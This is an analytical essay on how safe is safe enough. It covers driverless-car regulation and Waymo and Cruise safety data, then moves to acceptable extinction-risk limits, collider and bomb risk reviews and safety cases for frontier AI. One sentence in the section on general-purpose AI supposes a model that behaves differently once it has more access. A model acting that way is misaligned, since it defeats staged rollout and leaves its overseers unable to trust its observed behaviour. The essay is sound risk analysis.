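The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a manufacturer to document that its driving system is free of unreasonable risk in the traffic situations it will meet. An approval authority assesses the evidence, which can include simulations. The Commission defines risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to passengers and other road users is higher than it would be with a human driver providing a comparable service in comparable conditions.

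An annex adds an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice. British authorities once allowed Concorde one accident, rather than one death, per ten million hours from all system failures combined, and any such accident could kill a hundred people.

Britain has set a higher standard than average driving. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles that aim to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). A vehicle must be able to drive legally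 as well as safely.

The government published draft principles in June 2026 and consulted on them until 9 September. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the principles cover vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and changing road conditions, and ministers plan to put a final version before Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full system, including yearly checks on how each fleet performs, should be ready by late 2027.

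American manufacturers traditionally certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly once the cars are on the road. Since 2021, it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it oversees recalls. In California, a company also needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Under rules adopted in April 2026, the DMV can restrict part of a company's operations and police can cite the company for its cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

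### At least as good as what it replaces

European engineers call the EU's kind of comparison GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". The principle comes from French railways, where a new system was allowed no more overall risk than an existing system that did the same job. Engineers can derive this limit from accident records instead of deciding from first principles how many deaths are tolerable.

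GAMAB is less demanding than ALARP in one respect. Suppose a driverless car is half as dangerous as a human driver, and a £50 sensor would halve its risk again. The car passes GAMAB without the sensor, but under ALARP the manufacturer would almost certainly have to fit it. GAMAB also allows a new danger if the system reduces other dangers by more, so a train with worse doors could pass if its better brakes more than made up for the added risk.

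The limit tightens as technology improves. Once most taxis are driverless, new ones will have to match the existing ones instead of human drivers.

### Miles without a death

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated, in *Driving to Safety*, how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they killed no more people per mile than human drivers. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety through test driving alone before releasing the cars.

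Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drove about 51 million of those miles from April through June, so it probably passed 275 million in July.

Waymo's cars did not reach that distance without a death. In January 2025 a speeding car hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a second case from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him. Neither account suggests that the Waymo was at fault, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so both deaths count, and the required distance rises to about 580 million miles.

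This count somewhat overstates Waymo's death rate relative to the national rate. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash per 100 miles. The national rate uses the first method, while this count uses the second because it includes every death in a crash that involved a Waymo. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads.

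Even with a better count, there is too little data to show much about whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, compared with Waymo's two. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. It points instead to simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

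The EU's indicative criterion would be even harder to demonstrate. At 25 miles an hour, ten million hours is 250 million miles, so the 3/n rule would require 750 million miles without a death.

### What the injury figures show

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo's injury figures are more informative than its death figures. The table uses Waymo's data through June 2026. The human figures are estimates for average drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, and the confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty in those estimates.

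| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. However, the count of serious crashes may be too low, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it can't obtain the police report. Three missing cases would double the count, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

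The main doubt is whether Waymo chose the right human drivers for the comparison. It uses police data from the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

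The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars without automatic braking, so some critics think the comparison mostly shows the value of modern equipment. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed this objection in a study of insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Newer equipment seems to account for little of the difference.

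Britain's careful and competent driver is harder to use as a benchmark. Waymo tests its software against a model of a driver who is sober and watching the hazard, but it can't calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive that way. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs, compared with 82% lower than the average. Waymo would lose its advantage only if careful drivers' rate was less than about a fifth of the average.

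Researchers outside the company have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The institute also found that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate. Its president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer at a limited scale, but he warned, according to Infobae, that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

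Waymo combines results from many versions of its software, so the total might not reveal a bad update. But the results have been fairly stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the latest figure. This stability makes it more likely that Waymo's development method produces safe cars, but doesn't guarantee that the next version will be safe or that the cars will do as well on roads the figures exclude.

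### Koopman's objections to a better average

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that beating the average human driver isn't enough (see, for example, his 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*). One reason is that total deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. If human drivers killed 100 people a year in a city, including 20 pedestrians, and driverless cars killed 50, including 30 pedestrians, the roads would be safer overall but more dangerous for pedestrians.

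Waymo's figures are reassuring on this point, since injuries to pedestrians and cyclists have fallen at least as much as injuries in general. But the figures cover broad groups, so they don't show whether the cars are worse at noticing children or road workers. A small group could face more risk without changing the total much.

Defenders can reply that the people driverless cars save matter just as much, even though nobody can name them. Waymo cites RAND research in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This is a strong argument against a ban, but it doesn't excuse a company from correcting a danger it has created. In the 1990s, American airbags saved far more people than they killed, but some of those they killed were children. Regulators changed the rules so that manufacturers could fit gentler airbags,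 and later required better ones.

Koopman also objects that statistics don't excuse negligence. A motorist who speeds past a stopped school bus can't defend himself by pointing to 20 years without an accident. CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several had passed school buses that were flashing their red lights. Neither GAMAB nor a lower injury rate would make passing those buses acceptable. Britain's requirement that vehicles drive legally and California's decision to let police cite companies address the objection better.

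Thousands of cars with the same software may also all mishandle the same situation, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. Their failures had a common cause, as when two backup generators fail because they share contaminated fuel.

Companies reply that shared software also lets them fix every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers. But a fix can take months. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 in which a Waymo stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer, and moved forward into another car. Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished in early November. A fix may also fail. After the freeway incidents in May, Waymo recalled its fleet, updated the software and began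 returning to freeways in July. It recorded 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, though none caused a collision.

### How permission is withdrawn

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and responded as usual by pulling over, which dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

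Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is dangerous. A proof that the car always pulled over after a side collision would not have protected the woman, because the software misidentified what had happened.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It concluded that the cars were unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said the company had not initially shown them the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired later found that employees had tried to play the whole video but had connection problems, and had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

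Cruise had also published figures showing that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers, but these were of little use once the regulator doubted that the company was telling it everything. A regulator that relies on a developer's evidence has to be able to act when it no longer trusts the developer.

The DMV took narrower action against Waymo. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that on 11 November 2026 the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Three cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and the next day another had tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. Waymo can still operate on ordinary streets, and it chose to restrict freeway service in other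 states too.

The DMV imposed the ban without waiting for a car to hit a construction worker, and despite Waymo's good record on city streets. In practice, California is therefore applying a stricter standard than a comparison of averages.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

An AI developer could copy the way driverless cars entered service. Waymo used human safety drivers before removing them, expanded city by city, and carried passengers on ordinary streets before freeways. A developer could first release a model with limited tools to a few users, and add access to email, bank accounts or laboratories only when the results justified it. This would catch common failures early, but it would be less reliable against a model that behaved differently once it had more access.

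Compulsory crash reports are also worth copying. They let other researchers check Waymo's claims and let regulators notice patterns across accidents. AI incidents would be harder to count. A crash leaves damage at a known place and time, but a patient who follows an AI's bad medical advice may never tell anyone where it came from. The developer may also be the only one who knows how many people asked for medical advice.

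A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, much as Waymo can take its cars off the road, but it can't recall published weights or weapon instructions the model has already given someone.

The comparison is weakest where driving itself makes a car's risks easier to limit and measure. A car has one main task, on roads with published rules, and a regulator can forbid freeways while allowing city streets. A general-purpose model may both write software and advise on chemistry. Human drivers also provide a baseline, since Americans drive about three trillion miles a year and the police record many of their crashes. AI developers sometimes compare a model's risk with what people could already do without it, but there is no human record for a single system that advises millions of people at once.

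Most importantly, a car crash usually kills a few people at most. A hacker who took control of thousands of cars could do far more damage, but not on the scale of an engineered pandemic. Because each failure was likely to be limited, regulators could let the cars onto public streets before anyone knew their injury rate, and then restrict them when problems appeared. Waymo's 271 million miles are still too few to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, which was about one death per 92 million miles when Kalra and Paddock did their calculation. AI developers can't learn how often a model will cause a catastrophe by releasing it and counting the failures.

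## Can a catastrophe have an acceptable probability?

When one failure could kill millions, a regulator has to decide beforehand how small its probability must be. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators mostly set such limits by looking at the risks people already accept, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. For the risk of extinction, these methods produce limits that differ by many orders of magnitude.

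### Chosen and imposed risks

A skier accepts a risk of death that nobody would tolerate from a food preservative. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure the difference. He compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits, assuming that society had found roughly the right balance by trial and error. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also thought that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be about eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

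*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reexamined Starr's accident statistics and found them too thin to yield the kind of limit a regulator could apply to AI. Starr's curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: cars, airliners, electricity and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave about $100. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to the same data, the curves for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, so no single ratio separated them. They called any numerical ratio speculative.

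They also pointed out that people made their past choices with imperfect information. Someone who took up smoking in 1940 hadn't accepted the risk of lung cancer in any useful sense, because hardly anyone knew about it.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly what risks they found acceptable, since putting up with a risk doesn't show consent to it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that people in these studies consider the present risk of most activities too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption of a good balance between risk and benefit. The studies did support his claim that people tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities. But people also tend to rate voluntary hazards as familiar and controllable, so some of the tolerance Starr attributed to choice may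 come from familiarity and control. Dread was the best predictor of whether people wanted a hazard strictly regulated, while experts judged risk mostly by the expected number of deaths a year.

Frontier AI would probably do badly in such a survey. It is unfamiliar, it could kill many people at once, and it endangers people who have never used it. These are reasons to want a strict limit, but they don't determine what the limit should be. Survey answers can't easily determine it either, because respondents can say that a risk should be lower without giving anything up. *Risk Within Reason* adds that people have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000.

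A risk that most people accept may still be unfair to the rest. In 2003 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that everyone has a right not to have risks imposed on them. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition, because most people whom drivers endanger also benefit from roads. A factory that poisons one village to supply another can't meet it, however large the total benefit.

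Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, later proposed sorting people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and looking for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. The head of an AI company does all three, while a subsistence farmer may only bear the risk, and nobody has asked her whether she accepts it. Hansson allows a fair system to override the right against imposed risk, which avoids giving every person on Earth a veto. But somebody then has to show that the farmer will get a reasonable share of what AI produces.

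### Accidents that kill many people at once

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people die together. If AI gave everyone a 1-in-a-million chance of dying each year, British regulators would call each person's risk broadly acceptable. That would be true whether AI killed 8,000 people a year in separate accidents or had a 1-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion at once.

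Regulators therefore also use societal-risk curves, which plot how often accidents kill N or more people. Suppose accidents at a plant are expected to kill five people once in 200 years, 60 once in 10,000 years and 400 once in a million years. The height of the plant's curve at N = 50 is the combined frequency of the two larger accidents, about 1 in 9,900 a year. In R2P2, HSE proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, a limit this plant meets.

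That criterion is a single point. To judge larger accidents, regulators must also decide how quickly the limit falls as N rises:

limit(N) = 1/5,000 × (50/N)ᵃ.

If a = 1, an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare, so the limit multiplied by the number of deaths, N, is always 0.01 a year. If a = 2, as in Dutch guidelines for industrial sites, an accident ten times as deadly has to be 100 times as rare.

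The case for a = 1 is that each life counts equally. Slovic and colleagues point out that money for safety is limited, so giving extra weight to large accidents means accepting more deaths in small ones. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Bayer discusses the complaint that officials already overreact to dangers such as nuclear power and do too little about cars, diet and smoking. She notes that most people who die prematurely do not die in collective disasters.

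On the other hand, a large accident can also destroy the hospitals, firms and families that would have helped the survivors. Slovic and colleagues doubt that any formula based only on the number of deaths, N, can capture such effects. They suggest that people react to an accident partly as a warning of further trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths but transformed the nuclear industry.

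In practice, the limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels.

Extending the 50-death criterion to eight billion deaths gives about 1.3 in a trillion a year if a = 1, and about 8 in 10²¹ if a = 2. Eight billion is 160 million times 50, so the choice of slope changes the answer by the same factor. Nobody designed the curves for death tolls this large. HSE based its criterion on the risk from the oil and chemical plants around Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, and meant it for a single major industrial activity.

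The curves also assume that survivors can treat the injured, compensate the bereaved and change the rules, but extinction leaves no survivors. Nor could anyone show that a technology met a limit of 1.3 in a trillion a year, which corresponds to once in 800 billion years, almost 60 times the age of the universe. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, about 800 times that limit.

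### Limits proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested limiting the chance that AI causes human extinction to about 1 in 100 million a year. He reasons that regulators already expect nuclear meltdowns to be very rare, and that extinction should be much rarer because it would be far worse. He chose the figure by judgment rather than calculating it from a formula.

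The table shows how many deaths a year each limit would allow on average if the only possible accident killed everyone.

| Basis of the limit | Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's upper limit on individual risk to the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Britain's threshold for broadly acceptable individual risk | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
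| 50-death criterion, extended in proportion to N | 1.3 in a trillion | 0.01 |
| 50-death criterion, extended with N squared | 8 in 10²¹ | 0.00000000006 |

Russell's limit is therefore far stricter than the individual limits but 8,000 times looser than the proportional extension. The choice between Russell's limit and the proportional extension matters little at present, because AI researchers' median estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe exceeds both. Even if that chance were spread evenly over a thousand years, it would be about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 10,000 times Russell's limit.

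Comparing AI with natural dangers doesn't give a tighter limit. The 3/n rule gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record. People have existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule puts the natural risk of extinction below about 1 in 67,000 a year. The true risk may be much lower, but we can't establish that from such a short record.

A limit for humanity would also have to be divided among developers. If ten companies each used Russell's figure, the total risk could be ten times that figure. American space regulators faced a similar problem with rocket launches. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

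### Trading extinction against growth

Economists have tried to calculate how much extinction risk is worth taking. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford University considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains.

Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%, while the 1% risk of death costs the equivalent of 0.01v. Society should therefore continue as long as

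0.01v < 0.10, or v < 10.

Jones takes v to be about 6 today, so the AI is worth using at first. But v rises as people become richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

How quickly v rises depends on how much extra consumption improves people's wellbeing. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, then v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when people are about 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling as people get richer, one standard formula gives v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% above today's level. Society then stops after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

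Changing one assumption about the value of money thus raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 33%. Even the cautious version allows a risk of 1% a year, which is 100 times Britain's upper limit for a member of the public. The calculation also treats humanity as a single person who both takes the risk and benefits from the growth, so it leaves Hansson's question about the farmer unanswered.

Jones finds that people should accept larger gambles if AI also makes them live longer, because extra life doesn't lose its value as they grow rich. A dying 80-year-old might reasonably accept a gamble that the parents of a newborn might not. In a 2025 paper, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk would often be justified, even for people who care nothing about future generations. That result depends less on the hoped-for benefits of AI, so it is more useful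 to a regulator.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Scientists have occasionally had to assess a risk of extinction before going ahead with a project. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere by starting a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Hans Bethe's calculations soon indicated otherwise. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature, even with assumptions that favoured ignition. Although the United States had already exploded five atomic bombs by then, they added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so more work was highly desirable.

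Arthur Compton supervised the early atomic bomb research. After interviewing him, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. But Compton's memoir, published three years before the interview, gives no such number. In it, he recalled a decision never to build the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. Bethe later denied that anyone had calculated a probability.

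The memoir and Bethe's denial fit the physics better than Buck's account does. Comparing energy gained with energy lost gives a safety margin, and nobody can turn a margin into a probability without asking how likely the calculation is to be wrong. In 2025 Max Tegmark and colleagues nevertheless used the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a race to build highly advanced AI ends in a loss of human control, and urged AI companies to calculate it.

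The bomb designers' later work shows why the reliability of a calculation matters. They were expert physicists who knew the stakes were high, but in 1954 they underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. According to Ord and colleagues, it released 15 million, because the designers had left the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

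### The collider reviews

In 1999 some people feared that a new particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York, might create a "strangelet". This is a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, including on the Moon, without destroying it.

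This argument had a gap, because a cosmic ray that hits the Moon produces fast debris, whereas two beams colliding head-on might produce a slow strangelet with more time to react. One group of physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from these collisions would slow down, end up inside new stars and destroy them. The group used the number of stars that explode to calculate that the chance of disaster was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. With 6.5 billion people alive, that bound still allows up to 13 expected deaths a year.

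The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found another flaw. Reviewers had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that these disasters are rare. But even if such disasters were common, anyone able to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. If their argument is right, the risk is low enough to satisfy even the proportional extension of the British criterion.

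Physicists took a better approach to the risk that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a dangerous black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any black hole it made would evaporate at once. If the black hole didn't evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. If it had no charge, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

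Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. The paper objects that such a figure is of little use to a court, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far greater than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

### When the argument may be wrong

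Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. The argument supplies only the probability of X given A. The total is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

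P(X) ≈ 1/1,000,000,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000.

The second term contributes nearly all of the risk. Making the report's own figure a thousand times smaller would hardly change the total.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all biomedical papers were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The RHIC calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

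The probability of disaster given a flaw is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. The table gives approximate totals for an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in a million | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
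| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without further argument. This seems too harsh on the physicists, because no well-supported theory predicted dangerous black holes, and a mistake in a proof that black holes are harmless is not a reason to expect dangerous ones. AI developers are in a worse position. Many researchers already put the chance of catastrophe from AI at several per cent, and a flawed safety argument would leave developers with roughly that estimate.

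Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not prohibit everything that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the related worry that anyone could block a project by imagining a large enough disaster, arguing that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That is true, but it makes the formula less important for AI than for colliders, because someone who already estimates a 10% risk doesn't need to worry about an extra one in a million.

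The formula matters once a developer claims to have made the risk very small. Ord and colleagues apply it to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, the best estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times higher.

### Why the floor also applies to proofs

A formal proof that a system can't cause a catastrophe makes the first term of the formula zero, but the second term remains because the proof may rest on a false assumption.

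Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into those of theory, model and calculation. For a proof about an AI system, the theory might be the physics of the computer chip, and the model would describe the system, its surroundings and the harm to avoid. The calculation is the proof itself. If the chance of error is 1 in 10,000 for the theory and 1 in 1,000 each for the model and the calculation, the chance of at least one error is about 2.1 in 1,000. A machine-checked proof that reduces the chance of a calculation error to one in a million would lower the total only to about 1.1 in 1,000, because the theory and the model are still as likely to be wrong.

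A common program for searching a sorted list shows how this happens. The program repeatedly looks at the middle item, which it finds by adding the positions of the first and last items and halving the sum. The computer scientist Jon Bentley published a proof that the method was correct, but the proof assumed that numbers could be any size. On a real computer, the sum can become too large to store. Ord and colleagues report that the version in the standard Java library contained this error for nine years before anyone found it, because it appears only with very long lists.

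If a flaw in a developer's safety argument would leave a 1-in-10 yearly risk of extinction, the argument would need less than a 1-in-10-million chance of being flawed to meet Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year. No existing record of proofs, tests or safety cases could support that much confidence in a single argument. Three independent arguments, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, would be reliable enough together. But a proof, a test and a guard aren't independent if they all depend on the same list of dangers, because all three will miss a danger that isn't on it.

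A developer can also limit the harm if the argument is wrong, as a containment building does if a reactor's core melts. Keeping a model away from laboratories and the open internet could serve the same purpose. If this made a flaw in the argument 100 times less likely to lead to a catastrophe, it would lower the floor as much as making the argument 100 times more reliable.

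## What frontier AI developers and laws accept today

No leading AI company has published the probability of catastrophe that it would accept, and neither California nor the European Union has set one. Developers instead test what a model can do, add safeguards if its abilities pass certain levels, and argue that the result is safe enough to release. They increasingly present that argument as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

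### Safety cases and the Nimrod crash

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Regulations extended them to offshore oil and gas in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A regulator who relies on safety cases sets a goal and makes the owner explain how the plant meets it, instead of giving the owner a list of rules. The owner can then justify a design that no rule covers, but the regulator has to be able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

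A safety case contains claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. For the two-valve chemical plant, the main claim might be that the liquids will meet by accident no more than once in 1,000 years. The owner could support it by claiming that valve A jams at most once in 10,000 closings and that the sensor misses at most one jam in 100. The evidence is the test records for both devices. The argument is that an accident requires both to fail, and that they fail independently because grit from the valve can't reach the sensor. A reviewer can challenge that argument, because if grit does reach the sensor, the main claim may be false even if every test record is accurate.

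Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the arguments and evidence that support it. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form.

The standard warning about safety cases comes from the loss of a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably escaped and touched a hot-air pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it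 had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems handed over its part, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified.

Engineers call this "paper safety". An AI developer has no 30-year record to make it complacent, but once it has spent heavily on a model and announced a release date, it has a similar motive to look only for evidence that the model is safe.

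Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of defending a conclusion. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Some AI researchers have since suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise this suggestion because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. It still seems sensible, because someone whose job is to argue that a model is dangerous has no reason to stop looking once the safety case appears complete.

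### Safety cases for AI models

In 2024 two groups of researchers, one led by Joshua Clymer and the other by Marie Buhl, proposed safety cases for frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced models, started a research programme on them the same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) lists the arguments that safety cases typically use. A developer may argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had that ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it fails once a model becomes capable enough. AISI researchers have published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks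 and a sketch of a safety case that relies on safeguards.

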